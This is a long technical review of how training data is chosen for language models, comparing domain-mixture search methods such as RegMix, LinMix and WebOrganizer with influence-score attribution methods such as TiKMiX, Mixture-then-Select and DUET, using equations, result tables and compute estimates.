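Even a domain average is noisy if it comes from a single batch. In *Influence Guided Sampling for Domain Adaptation of Text Retrievers*, Doshi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that this noise was a problem for gradient-based methods when training retrievers, models that turn texts into vectors for search. Their alternative takes a few real training steps on each dataset and measures how much performance on the target changes. It used between a quarter and two thirds as much GPU compute as the gradient-based methods and found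 better datasets to train on. However, retrievers are much smaller than most language models and are trained on a different objective.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *TiKMiX*, use full influence functions, including the Hessian, to score domains. They define the group influence of a set of documents $S$, which in the sign convention used here is

$$s_S = \nabla L_{\text{target}}(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1} \sum_{i \in S} \nabla \ell_i(\theta^*).$$

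The group score $s_S$ is exactly the sum of the individual influence scores, because multiplying by a matrix and then adding gives the same result as adding and then multiplying. It therefore misses the same interactions between documents during training that they argue a sum of individual scores would miss. The group formula does save compute, because a program can add up a whole domain's gradients and multiply by the inverse Hessian once.

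TiKMiX computes the influence of each domain on each of several validation tasks. It then searches for domain weights that give a high total influence, similar gains on every task and a reasonably even spread over the domains, without making any task worse than under the old mixture. Wang and colleagues divided a web corpus into 26 topics and trained models with 1 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, changing the mixture during training. The models averaged 45.5 on nine benchmarks, compared with 43.9 for RegMix.

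Some of that gain may come from changing the mixture during training, which RegMix doesn't do. A version that used losses in place of influence averaged 44.3, so influence probably accounts for most of the difference. TiKMiX also found its mixture with about a fifth of the compute RegMix used, but this hardly matters here, since both searches took less than 0.1% as much compute as the final run.

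In a second version, Wang and colleagues tried to capture interactions between domains by computing the influence of many blends and fitting decision trees to the results. This version averaged 45.9. But by their formula, a blend's influence is just the weighted average of its domains' influences, so the trees would have no interactions to fit. The extra 0.4 points may come from the different search procedure or from chance.

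### Mixture search as a datamodel over domains

RegMix and Olmix estimate the value of a domain from finished training runs instead of gradients. Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026), in *LinMix*, point out that such a regression is a datamodel with domains in place of documents. They start from the usual assumption of a linear datamodel, that each training sequence changes the target loss by a fixed amount. Suppose a proxy trains on $r$ sequences, which it draws at random within each domain according to the shares $w$. Its expected loss is then

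$$\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{target}}] = c - r\sum_{k} w_k\, \bar{s}_k,$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\bar{s}_k$ is the mean datamodel score of the sequences in domain $k$. If every sequence is its own domain, this is an ordinary datamodel over examples. If the whole corpus is one domain, there is nothing to tune.

In a mixture search, differences between documents within a domain add noise. Two proxies with the same domain shares draw different documents, so their losses differ, especially if the documents vary widely in value. In the example above, a proxy that draws one document from B may get a score of 3, 0 or −3. A mixture search needs more runs to average out this variation, which attribution would try to exploit.

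Baniecki and colleagues also changed which mixtures the proxies train on. RegMix and Olmix draw random mixtures around the corpus's natural proportions. In LinMix, each domain is either at its maximum share or absent. LinMix puts the domains in a random order and fills each to its maximum until the shares sum to one. The next proxy uses the reverse order, so it trains mostly on domains that the first one left out. In the main experiments, the maximum was nearly six times each domain's natural share, so each proxy trained on domains making up roughly a sixth of the corpus. These contrasts make the effect of each domain easier to see. To build the final mixture, LinMix fills the domains to their maximums in order of estimated value.

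The experiments used 200 billion tokens of web text, divided into 24 topics or 288 domains, each combining a topic with a format such as academic writing or news. The table shows the accuracy of 1-billion-parameter models trained on 32 billion tokens. ARC consists of school science questions, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. The developer chose a separate mixture for each benchmark.

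| Mixture | ARC, 24 domains | ARC, 288 domains | HellaSwag, 24 domains | HellaSwag, 288 domains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural proportions | 43.7 | 43.6 | 54.3 | 54.1 |
| RegMix | 49.6 | 44.9 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Olmix | 48.6 | 43.5 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| LinMix | 51.0 | 51.1 | 56.8 | 61.5 |

With 24 domains, LinMix had slightly higher accuracy, and RegMix had slightly lower loss on both benchmarks. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the methods were about equally good. With 288 domains, LinMix led by more than six points on both benchmarks.

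Baniecki and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contrasting mixtures. With 288 domains, random mixtures usually broke the limits unless they stayed close to the natural proportions, and mixtures that close together barely differed in loss. No regression fitted to them predicted the ranking of new mixtures with a correlation above 0.39. But their follow-up test suggests that the type of regression mattered more. A plain linear regression on the same random-mixture proxies chose a mixture that scored 59.7 on HellaSwag, compared with 55.0 for the exponential formula, so a regression can evidently rank mixtures badly and still pick a good one. Using the contrasting mixtures added only another 1.8 points.

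LinMix also did well on a pool of 40 domains that included code and mathematics. On MBPP, a benchmark of short programming problems, models with 4 billion parameters solved 44.4% with LinMix and 30.4% with either RegMix or the natural proportions. Results like this raise the standard for attribution, because a study that compares attribution with RegMix may be using a baseline that a developer could have improved a good deal without scoring any documents.

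### What finer domains can and can't do

In the six-document example, suppose the developer notices that only the documents scoring 5 and 3 are tutorials. Separating tutorials from other documents splits each domain in two, and the four new domains have means of 5, 0.5, 3 and −1.5. The best mixture takes both tutorials and one random document from the rest of A, for an average score of 2.83. This mixture achieves 92% of the possible gain, compared with 50% before the split. A split unrelated to how useful the documents are would gain almost nothing.

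The LinMix results mostly fit this pattern. Going from 24 to 288 domains raised its advantage over the natural proportions on HellaSwag from 2.5 to 7.4 points. Apparently a page's format affects how useful it is for this task, and topics alone don't capture that. On ARC, accuracy hardly changed, although the loss on correct answers improved.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the larger search had twice as many proxies, each with twice the parameters and twice the tokens. By the usual estimate, the 24-domain search took about a third as much compute as the final run, and the 288-domain search took about 2.6 times as much. The proxies would take little compute relative to training a much larger target model, but the mixture would still have to suit that model.

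The survey by Chen and colleagues lists finer domains as a promising direction for research on mixing. Regression limits how fine the domains can be, because it has to estimate a separate value for every domain from the same set of training runs. The limits on repetition make this harder, since each run has to include many domains at once and so provides less information about any one of them. If every domain has the same limit relative to its size, the analysis by Baniecki and colleagues implies that the squared error in a domain's estimated value grows with the square of the number of domains. Twelve times as many domains would then need 144 times as many proxies for equally accurate values.

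A good mixture doesn't need such accurate values, since errors partly cancel when it includes dozens of domains. But gradient methods can work with much finer domains than regression, because one trained model can be used to score any document or group of documents. The best domain size depends on how noisy the scores are. If they are very noisy, a developer may do better to average them over a few hundred well-chosen domains than to act on each score.

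### Large changes of weight

The relation between scores and shares describes a slope, which can poorly predict the effect of a large change. In the invented formula used earlier, the loss on code is $1 + 2\exp(-2w_{\text{code}})$. With 10% code, the loss is 2.64 and falls at a rate of 3.27 as the share rises. Extending that line to 90% code predicts a loss of about 0.02, but the real value is 1.33, and the formula never goes below 1.

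Following the slope can also mislead a developer into giving every available percentage point to the highest-scoring domain. In Dynamic Gradient Alignment, Fan and colleagues prove that if the target text is a mixture of the training domains and there is enough data, the target's own shares are an optimal mixture. For a target that is half code and half prose, it is therefore optimal to train on half of each, even if code has the higher score when training begins. As the model learns code, code's score falls and prose becomes more valuable, so a method that keeps re-estimating the scores can adjust the mixture.

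In the LinMix experiments with 24 domains, the purely linear rule for HellaSwag gave four topics as much weight as their limits allowed: health, home and hobbies, food, and adult content. The resulting model scored 54.3, the same as with natural proportions. Baniecki and colleagues then assumed that each further increase in a domain's share helps less than the last. This gave weight to four more topics and raised the score to 56.8, the figure in the table. No text repeated in either run, so repetition can't explain the narrow mixture's lower score. The most likely cause is a lack of variety.

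### Repeated text

An influence score for a small change in weight doesn't show whether a larger share would add new documents or only repeat ones already used. Short proxy runs don't show this either, so Olmix has to limit repetition separately.

The problem also affects methods that choose data by resemblance to the target. Grangier and Iter (2021), in *The Trade-offs of Domain Adaptation for Neural Language Models*, show that importance sampling and influence functions both amount to training with weighted examples, but justify the weights differently. Importance sampling weights each text by how much more probable it is in the target data than in the corpus. They note that any such selection brings the training data closer to the target but also shrinks the training set, which makes the model more likely to overfit.

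Fan and colleagues compared Dynamic Gradient Alignment with importance sampling over domains and found that gradient alignment did significantly better when the domains had little text. Importance sampling sets the shares before training, so it keeps drawing on a small domain after the model has begun to memorize it. Gradient alignment can adjust the shares as this happens, presumably because the model's gradients on memorized text are small and no longer help with the target. An influence score that a developer updates during training therefore contains information about memorization that a fixed mixture lacks.

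### Effects of groups

Adding up scores also ignores how examples affect each other's value. If the weight of example $i$ changes by $\delta_i$, a more accurate estimate of the change in loss is

$$\Delta L_{\text{target}} \approx -\sum_i s_i\,\delta_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i\sum_j h_{ij}\,\delta_i\,\delta_j, \qquad h_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 L_{\text{target}}}{\partial \lambda_i\,\partial \lambda_j}.$$

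Redundant documents have a positive $h_{ij}$, so deleting both does more harm than their separate scores suggest. Documents that depend on each other have a negative $h_{ij}$. For example, a page that defines some notation and a page that uses it may each be nearly worthless alone. Deleting 1,000 documents involves 1,000 individual scores but almost half a million pairs, so small interactions can add up to a large error.

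Each of the 500 interchangeable explanations of photosynthesis, for example, has a score close to zero, so their mean score is also close to zero. But if no other text covers the subject, a model trained without all 500 would not learn it. A mixture search that treats these pages as a domain would detect this loss, because it trains some of its proxy models without them. Its regression estimates something like the average effect of adding the domain to a random collection of other domains, which Baniecki and colleagues relate to the Banzhaf value, a measure of a player's contribution in game theory. In this case the mixture search, though coarser, would value the pages more accurately than attribution.

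Still, sums of influence scores carry information about large groups. Wang and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on ten mixtures and found a correlation of 0.79 between each mixture's total influence and the model's average benchmark score. Interactions between examples clearly didn't make the sums uninformative. But ten mixtures are few, and the test doesn't show that the scores could separate the best two or three.

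### Opposite effects inside a domain

When a domain's helpful and harmful documents cancel out, the relation between scores and shares still holds, but the average is a poor guide to what the domain contains. Domain B has a mean score of 0, the same as a domain of three documents that have no effect. A mixture search treats these domains alike and would drop B, even though it contains the second-best document in the corpus.

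Finer domains help if some label separates the good documents from the bad, and a document filter helps if the bad ones are also badly written. Attribution has an advantage in the remaining cases, where documents look alike but push the model in opposite directions. These cases also depend most on getting the direction right (not swapping B's 3 and −3, for example), and influence scores seemed unreliable at this in the abstention experiments by Luo and colleagues.

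## Once the mixture is tuned, what does choosing examples add?

In the six-document example, the best mixture captured half of the possible gain, and getting the other half required picking the right documents. For a real corpus, the split has to be measured experimentally. In the clearest pretraining experiment, the mixture raised accuracy by 3 points, and document filters added about 1.5 more. Researchers seem to have combined influence scores with a tuned mixture only in fine-tuning. One such study found a gain of about 4 points, and another leaves it unclear whether ordinary influence scores help at all.

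### Adding a filter to a tuned mixture

A developer must divide web text into domains before tuning the mixture, because a crawl doesn't come with any. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) defined 24 topics, such as health and software development, and 24 formats, such as tutorials, academic writing and comment sections. They labelled a sample of pages with a large language model, trained two small classifiers to reproduce the labels, and applied the classifiers to a cleaned corpus of 200 billion tokens. Knowing a page's topic helped little in predicting its format. Clustering the pages by similarity mostly recovered topics, so a developer who relied on clusters would largely miss the formats.

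They tuned the mixture with RegMix, using 512 proxy models of 50 million parameters each for topics and another 512 for formats. The targets were HellaSwag and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. Tuning for MMLU greatly increased the share of science and technology and also favoured academic writing. Tuning for HellaSwag favoured tutorials above all, along with pages about homes, hobbies and fashion. The main experiments used a compromise mixture tuned for both.

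Tuning a mixture over all 576 combinations of topic and format would have taken a lot of compute and been noisy, so Wettig and colleagues multiplied each topic's share by each format's share. If the topic mixture is 20% science and the format mixture is 10% tutorials, science tutorials get 2%. This is a reasonable shortcut when topic and format are nearly independent in the corpus, although their effects on the model might still interact.

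They then trained models with 1 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens and tested them on nine benchmarks. In the combined runs, the mixture set a token quota for each domain, and a filter filled each quota with the highest-scoring documents, so a gardening page could be included with a score too low for a physics page. They tried the FineWeb-Edu filter, which predicts how a language model would rate a document's educational value, and the DCLM filter, which gives high scores to text that resembles a reference set made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations.

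| Training data | MMLU | HellaSwag | Average of nine benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random draw from the corpus | 30.3 | 57.5 | 51.6 |
| Tuned mixture | 32.7 | 60.1 | 54.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 34.3 | 56.0 | 54.2 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter within the tuned mixture | 34.2 | 62.5 | 56.2 |
| DCLM filter | 33.4 | 59.0 | 55.1 |
| DCLM filter within the tuned mixture | 33.8 | 63.1 | 56.1 |

The FineWeb-Edu filter gained 2.6 points over a random draw, and the DCLM filter gained 3.5. On top of the tuned mixture, they added 1.6 and 1.5 points, which is about three fifths and a little over two fifths of those gains. The mixture's benefit also shrank, from 3.0 points by itself to 2.0 on top of the FineWeb-Edu filter and 1.0 on top of the DCLM filter.

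The DCLM filter beat the FineWeb-Edu filter by 0.9 points when each was used alone, and that lead disappeared once the mixture was fixed. Most attribution papers report a selection method's gain over random data, but ranking methods by that gain may be a poor guide to which would add most for a developer who already tunes mixtures.

On the seven benchmarks that weren't targets, the tuned mixture gained an average of 3.2 points over a random draw, and the filters added another 1.4 and 1.3. This suggests that the gains don't come mainly from specializing in the two target benchmarks.

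The HellaSwag results show why the combination works. Used alone, the FineWeb-Edu filter lowered the HellaSwag score by 1.5 points, presumably because pages about homes and hobbies don't look educational. Within the tuned mixture, the same filter raised the score by 2.4 points. The mixture already had a quota for those pages, so the filter only had to select the better ones, which it evidently did well. Document scores can be useful for comparing documents within a domain but misleading for choosing which domains to use. Influence scores could have the same weakness.

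The experiment's design limited what the filters could add. Wettig and colleagues tuned the mixture using proxy models trained on documents drawn at random within each domain, and they didn't retune it after adding a filter. The best domain shares may change once a filter chooses the documents.

The other limit is the amount of text. The final run used 29 billion of the 200 billion tokens, or 14.5%, and the search could raise a domain to at most 6.5 times its natural share. At that limit, the run uses about 94% of the domain's text (0.145 × 6.5), so the filter can reject almost nothing. The domains with the largest increases thus left the least room for choosing documents. A larger pool would leave more room, but the Olmo 3 team trained on 5.93 trillion tokens from a pool of 9.31 trillion, so a developer with a large run may be able to reject even less text and may have to select by repeating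 the best documents instead.

### How much of a filter's benefit is its mixture?

In a second experiment, Wettig and colleagues measured the filter's implicit mixture, which is the share of the filtered data that fell into each combination of topic and format. They then trained a new model on documents drawn at random from the unfiltered corpus in the same proportions. The new training data therefore matched the filter's mixture but did not use its choices of documents within each topic and format.

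The FineWeb-Edu filter's mixture raised average accuracy to 53.8, achieving 84% of the filter's gain. The DCLM filter's mixture raised it to 52.8, only 35% of that filter's gain. The table divides each filter's gain into the part achieved by its mixture and the rest, and includes the marginal gain over the tuned mixture for comparison.

| Gain in average accuracy | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
| --- | --- | --- |
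| The filter, compared with a random draw | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Its implicit mixture with random documents, compared with a random draw | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Choosing documents within the implicit mixture | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| Choosing documents within the tuned mixture | 1.6 | 1.5 |

The FineWeb-Edu filter added 1.6 points to the tuned mixture, four times as much as it added to its own implicit mixture, so the 84% doesn't mean that the filter is nearly redundant once a mixture is tuned. The value of choosing documents apparently depends on which domains they come from. Some of the difference between the two results may also be chance, since each figure is a small gap between benchmark averages. The four estimates of what choosing documents adds average about 1.5 points.

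The percentage also depends on how finely the developer divides the corpus. Topic shares alone reproduced 29% of the FineWeb-Edu filter's gain, format shares alone reproduced 33%, and the two together reproduced 84%. If every document were its own domain, the implicit mixture would be the filter's selection and would reproduce the whole gain. A claim that most of a method's benefit comes from the mixture therefore means little without a description of the domains.

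The tuned mixture scored 54.6, higher than both implicit mixtures, as one might expect from the six-document example. It also had an advantage because its targets were two of the test benchmarks.

The filters changed the text far more than their effect on domain shares would suggest. Training on data from the FineWeb-Edu filter raised the model's perplexity on held-out web text from 12.1 to 14.7, while its implicit mixture raised it only to 12.9. Most of the change in the data was within domains, although most of the accuracy gain came from the domain shares. The DCLM filter seems to respond to something that topic and format labels don't record. Wettig and colleagues mention misspellings and factual errors as examples of what such labels miss.

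### From filters to influence scores

Neither filter estimates a document's effect on training, so any conclusion about attribution is an inference. No published pretraining experiment appears to add influence selection to a tuned mixture, or to train a model on the mixture implied by an influence method's selections. The DsDM experiments did not compare against a tuned mixture, and TiKMiX used influence only to set domain shares.

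Attribution might add more than the filters did. DsDM selected a sofa advertisement for SQuAD, and raising the share of a topic or format would not have singled it out. In that respect DsDM looks more like the DCLM filter, whose benefit came mostly from choosing examples within domains. Influence scores also take a stated target into account, which neither filter does.

Choosing examples probably adds less once the mixture is tuned. Influence scores are more reliable when averaged over a domain than for single examples, and a tuned mixture already contains the information in those averages. Tuning a mixture for DsDM's three target tasks might also have produced some of DsDM's gains.

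A developer who tunes mixtures will usually have a filter too. On the figures for WebOrganizer, Wettig and colleagues' labelling system, attribution would therefore have to improve on 56.2, not on 54.6. In the short pretraining test by Jiao and colleagues, the best attribution method and an educational-value classifier did about equally well. That could mean attribution is a substitute for a filter, so using both would gain little, or that the two find different good documents, so using both could gain a lot.

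### Mixture-then-Select

Fine-tuning runs are short enough that researchers can test the combination directly. In *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples*, Zhang, Wang and Li (2026) divided 50,000 instruction-tuning examples from 13 public sources into eight domains, such as mathematics, code and dialogue. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples chosen from these. They measured utility, the fraction by which fine-tuning reduces the loss on held-out examples, averaged over the eight domains. A utility of 0 means no improvement, and 1 would mean no remaining loss.

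Their argument for tuning the mixture begins with interactions between examples. Let $v_j$ be the utility of training on example $j$ alone, and let $\varphi_{ij}$ be the amount by which training on $i$ and $j$ together exceeds $v_i + v_j$. The utility of a set $S$ is then approximately

$$u(S) \approx \sum_{j \in S} v_j + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq S} \varphi_{ij}.$$

This resembles the second-order estimate for changes of weight, except that it describes whole sets of examples. Now replace every interaction between domains $c$ and $d$ with the average for that pair of domains, $\bar{\varphi}_{cd}$. If the set contains $n_c$ examples from domain $c$, the interactions between domains add up to

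$$\sum_{c<d} n_c\, n_d\, \bar{\varphi}_{cd},$$

which depends only on the mixture. Suppose code and mathematics examples tend to help each other. A set with 500 of each contains 250,000 pairs that cross the two domains, while a set with 900 of one and 100 of the other contains 90,000. The even split gets 2.8 times as much of this mutual help. A developer who adds up individual scores would miss it entirely.

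The resulting method, Mixture-then-Select, works as follows:

1. Fine-tune on a number of trial sets and fit a formula that predicts utility from the number of examples in each domain.
2. Find the numbers with the highest predicted utility.
3. Within each domain, take that many of the highest-scoring examples.

The third step can use any attribution score. The main results use what Zhang and colleagues call oracle scores, which are meant to measure $v_j$, the value of each example on its own. Measuring this exactly would take one training run per example, but Zhang and colleagues list only eight calibration runs in the method's compute, so the scores are presumably estimates.

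Zhang and colleagues also prove that the method's shortfall from the best possible set grows only in proportion to the number of examples chosen. This guarantee is of little practical use because, with the constants they measured on this pool, it allows a shortfall of about 25, while utility can't exceed 1. The proof also assumes that more training data never lowers utility, but fine-tuning on all 50,000 examples gave a utility of 0.548, compared with 0.694 for the best 1,000.

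### Does the mixture matter more than the scores?

The table shows results for three kinds of score and three ways of dividing the 1,000 examples among domains. EL2N is a simple score for how wrong the model's predictions are on an example. It doesn't estimate the effect of training on that example.

| How the examples were chosen | Oracle scores | EL2N | LESS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned mixture, then the top scores in each domain | 0.694 | 0.597 | 0.591 |
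| Equal shares, then the top scores in each domain | 0.666 | 0.567 | 0.576 |
| Top scores in the whole pool | 0.603 | 0.567 | 0.548 |

A random 1,000 examples scored 0.549, so LESS without a mixture rule did no better than random selection. Among the mixing methods, DoReMi scored 0.627 and RegMix 0.657. The best combination scored clearly higher than all of these.

The scores and the mixture mattered about equally in Zhang and colleagues' results, which don't support their conclusion that "mixture matters more than attribution". Replacing the oracle scores in the best combination with scores from LESS loses 0.103. Keeping the oracle scores but replacing the mixture rule with a ranking of the whole pool loses 0.091. With 5,000 examples instead of 1,000, the two losses are 0.067 and 0.070.

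Varying the inputs to the prediction formula gives a similar result. In a related version of the method, Zhang and colleagues predicted utility from both the domain counts and summary statistics of the scores, and reached 0.693. The formula reached 0.604 with only the domain counts and 0.630 with only the score statistics.

A narrower version of the claim holds up better. If a developer can choose only between EL2N and LESS, the choice hardly matters, since their results differ by 0.006 under the learned mixture. Using the learned mixture instead of ranking the whole pool adds 0.030 with EL2N and 0.043 with LESS. Even so, a developer could get much of the benefit from equal shares, without learning a mixture. With oracle scores, the learned mixture adds 0.091, and equal shares alone add 0.063.

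The paper also reports that replacing the oracle scores with EL2N keeps 97% of the method's utility, but that figure is for selecting 5,000 examples. It is 86% in the main setting of 1,000 examples, and 94% for 3,500 examples from a larger pool of 200,000. All three percentages make EL2N look like a better substitute than it is, because random selection already provides most of the utility. EL2N keeps only about a third of the gain over random selection with 1,000 examples (0.048 of 0.145), and about three quarters with the larger pool.

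### The missing comparison

Comparing the learned mixture filled with examples chosen by score to the same mixture filled at random would show what choosing examples adds. The main experiments don't include this comparison. RegMix and DoReMi come closest, but Zhang and colleagues say only that these used "fixed within-domain selection", without explaining how that selection worked.

If RegMix's examples were chosen at random, its 0.657 is what a tuned mixture achieves without scores. Oracle scores would then add roughly 0.04, and LESS scores might do harm, since the combination with LESS reached only 0.591. If the examples were chosen by oracle scores, RegMix did slightly worse than equal shares with the same scores, and the comparison doesn't measure the value of scoring. In either case, the combination with LESS scored below both RegMix and DoReMi, so these results give no evidence that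 an ordinary influence method improves on a tuned mixture.

In a later test, Zhang and colleagues did fill a partly learned mixture at random. Its shares were the average of the learned shares and the pool's natural proportions. It reached a utility of 0.297, compared with 0.289 for equal shares filled with the top-scoring examples, so here a better mixture helped slightly more than better examples. But this is one of two conditions they chose to highlight, each method had three training runs, and the domain labels were deliberately ambiguous. The utilities are also less than half those in the main experiments, which makes the two sets of results hard to compare.

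Other inconsistencies make the small differences hard to trust. In a breakdown of the main experiment by domain, equal shares average 0.620 instead of 0.666, and LESS averages 0.579 instead of 0.548. Both discrepancies are larger than the 0.028 by which the learned mixture beats equal shares. That lead also depends on how many examples are selected. Equal shares were ahead by 0.065 with 500 examples and tied with the learned mixture with 2,500.

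The differences nearly disappear on ordinary benchmarks. With a single fixed selection, Zhang and colleagues' method averages 64.0 on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and science, compared with 63.7 for RegMix, 63.2 for DoReMi and 62.8 for LESS. They also report clearer leads, using the best setting they observed for each benchmark. Those results average 65.6 on the same four benchmarks, so most of the apparent lead comes from picking the best setting each time.

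When Zhang and colleagues reused the examples selected for Qwen3-8B to train a smaller Llama model, the combined method did no better than equal shares. When they kept the Qwen mixture but computed new scores with the Llama model, it beat equal shares by 0.091. Only the mixture carried over between model families, so a developer who relies on attribution may have to repeat the scoring for each new model but could reuse the same mixture for several.

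### DUET: influence scores inside the mixture search

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *DUET*, ran the missing comparison, with and without influence scores in an otherwise identical search. Their method also avoids a weakness of adding a selector after tuning the mixture. Write $\mathcal{S}(w)$ for all the training sets of a given size whose domain shares are $w$. Then

$$\min_{S} L_{\text{target}}(S) = \min_{w}\ \min_{S \in \mathcal{S}(w)} L_{\text{target}}(S).$$

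If a developer judges each mixture by the best examples available for it, the best training set overall is the best set within the best mixture, and the developer can search over mixtures first without missing it. The best share for a domain full of junk might be small when the developer samples from it at random, but large if the developer can find its few excellent documents.

DUET approximates this with the following steps:

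1. Fine-tune a separate model on each domain and compute every example's influence on held-out text from the same domain.
2. Propose a mixture by Bayesian optimization, which uses the results so far to predict how each untried mixture will perform and how uncertain that prediction is.
3. Fill the mixture by sampling within each domain, with a higher chance for examples with higher influence scores.
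4. Fine-tune the model on the result, measure its accuracy on the target task, and return to step 2.

The sampling in step 3 keeps some lower-scoring examples, which should preserve more variety than taking only the top of the ranking. Chen and colleagues ran ten rounds, selecting 10,000 examples each time from up to nine question-answering and text datasets. The table shows the best accuracy in the ten rounds when they fine-tuned all parameters of two models. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics problems. The pool included TruthfulQA examples when TruthfulQA was the target, but they removed the GSM8K examples when GSM8K was the target.

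| Model and target task | LESS | Tuned mixture only | Tuned mixture with influence scores | Gain from influence scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TruthfulQA | 51.7 | 60.1 | 64.3 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, TruthfulQA | 63.2 | 70.1 | 73.5 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 74.4 | 81.0 | 85.1 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, GSM8K | 80.2 | 84.1 | 88.6 | 4.5 |

This is the best direct evidence that influence scores can add to a tuned mixture. The gains are similar for both models and both tasks, and are several times the reported variation of about one point or less. Neither component was enough by itself. In separate experiments with LoRA adapters, Chen and colleagues tested four targets. Random selection averaged 53.0, choosing the highest influence scores without a mixture search averaged 58.3, and combining influence scores with the search averaged 66.5. Replacing the influence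 functions with LESS inside the search gave 64.4, so LESS was much more useful with a tuned mixture than its results without one would suggest.

Choosing the mixture still mattered more than choosing the examples. In one ten-round search for TruthfulQA that used influence sampling throughout, the worst mixture scored 40, equal shares scored 47 and the best mixture scored 60. The best mixture took 84% of its examples from TruthfulQA's training data. In the LoRA experiments, fine-tuning on that dataset alone scored 59.0, compared with 59.8 for DUET. When one domain is so close to the target, a developer hardly needs either method. GSM8K is a better test because its search included no GSM8K examples, and the influence scores helped just as much there.

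The search received the target task's accuracy after every round, and the table reports the best round. This inflates the absolute scores and makes the comparison with LESS unfair, because LESS had no access to this feedback. It shouldn't greatly distort the comparison between DUET with and without influence scores, since both versions had the same advantage.

The contribution of the influence scores is less clear. Chen and colleagues computed them on held-out text from each example's own domain, not on the target task, because DUET is for developers who can't see the target data. A high score means an example helps the model learn the rest of its dataset. Much of the benefit could come from avoiding mislabelled or unusual examples, which an ordinary quality filter might also remove. The experiments compare influence functions with LESS and with a method that selects for variety, but not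 with a quality filter, so they don't show whether the scores improve on a tuned mixture combined with a filter.

Chen and colleagues expect the method to work for pretraining too. But in the LoRA experiments, DUET made a single pass over 10,000 examples at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, and influence estimates work much better for short runs with low learning rates than for pretraining. DUET's gain of about four points is therefore more likely to overstate than understate what influence scores would add to a tuned mixture in pretraining.

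## Which method gives more for the same compute?

For a small model, searching for a mixture takes far less compute than scoring every document, and scoring in DsDM took more compute than the better data saved in training. For a very large model, either method can take so little compute relative to training that the choice depends mainly on how much each improves the model. The best equal-compute study covers only fine-tuning, and it found influence scores worth computing only when the model being trained was about ten times as large as the one that computed the scores.

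### Counting operations

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter per token. The forward pass, which makes the prediction, takes two, and the backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes four. A gradient-based influence score needs both passes, so scoring a token takes about as much compute as training the scoring model on it.

RegMix trained 512 proxy models to choose a data mixture, each with 1 million parameters and 1 billion training tokens, which took about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. The 1-billion-parameter target model trained on 25 billion tokens, or 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations, so the search added about 2% to the compute of the final run. RegMix reports the same percentage, but it doesn't count the parameters that store the vocabulary. If the proxy models have about 15 million parameters, as Olmix found, and all of them take part in the computation, the search added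 closer to 30%.

DsDM's pool, C4, has about 222 billion tokens. Scoring it once with a 125-million-parameter model takes 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations, nearly as many as training the 1.3-billion-parameter target model on 26 billion tokens (2.0 × 10²⁰). Engstrom and colleagues used four scoring models to average out chance differences between training runs. Training each of the four on 84 billion tokens took 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations in total, and the four scoring passes took another 6.7 × 10²⁰. The scoring figures are probably a little low, because computing a separate gradient for each sequence takes longer than computing one average gradient for a batch.

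Call everything a developer spends on finding the data the discovery cost. If this is $r$ times the compute of the final run, and the selected data give a compute multiplier of $M$ when only the final run counts, then the multiplier with everything counted is

$$\frac{M}{1+r}.$$

For DsDM's largest model, $M$ is 2 and $r$ is about 4.5, so the true multiplier is 0.36. The compute used for scoring and training together could have trained a model with about 3 billion parameters on random data, but 1.8 billion were enough to match DsDM.

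### Larger target models

Suppose $m$ scoring models with $N_s$ parameters each score a pool of $P$ tokens, and the target model has $N_t$ parameters and trains on $T$ tokens. Leaving out the compute for training the scoring models,

$$r_{\text{attribution}} = \frac{m\,N_s\,P}{N_t\,T}.$$

For a mixture search with $K$ proxies, each with $N_p$ parameters and trained on $T_p$ tokens, the ratio is

$$r_{\text{mixture}} = \frac{K\,N_p\,T_p}{N_t\,T}.$$

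Attribution takes more compute as the pool grows, because it has to process every document it scores. A mixture search needs only a sample from each domain, so its compute doesn't depend on the size of the pool.

Both ratios fall as the target model grows. If the pool stays the same and the developer trains on 20 tokens per parameter, as Engstrom and colleagues did, doubling the model's size cuts each ratio to a quarter. But a 7-billion-parameter model would then need 140 billion tokens, or 63% of C4, so the developer could reject at most 37% of it. If the pool has to grow in proportion to the training tokens, doubling the model's size only halves the ratio for attribution.

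The table applies the formulas to four possible runs. The mixture search uses 75 proxy models with 30 million parameters, each trained on 3 billion tokens, as in Olmix. Attribution uses DsDM's four scoring models, and the figures include the compute for training them. The last two rows use the size of the Olmo 3 pool, 9.31 trillion tokens.

| Target model and training data | Pool | Mixture search, relative to the final run | Attribution, relative to the final run |
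| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 billion parameters, 26 billion tokens | C4 | 20% | 450% |
| 7 billion parameters, 140 billion tokens | C4 | 0.7% | 16% |
| 7 billion parameters, 5.93 trillion tokens | Olmo 3 | 0.02% | 11% |
| 32 billion parameters, 5.93 trillion tokens | Olmo 3 | 0.004% | 2.5% |

A method saves compute overall if $r$ is less than $M - 1$. If DsDM's 2× gain held at larger sizes, the compute saved would equal the compute used for scoring when the target model had about 2.8 billion parameters. But a developer who already tunes mixtures and filters documents should count only the marginal gain. If that were 1.05×, the target model would need about 12 billion parameters and 250 billion tokens to reach that point, which is more text than C4 contains. At the scale in the last row of the table, a marginal gain of 1.025× would be enough, so the compute for scoring is not much of an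 obstacle.

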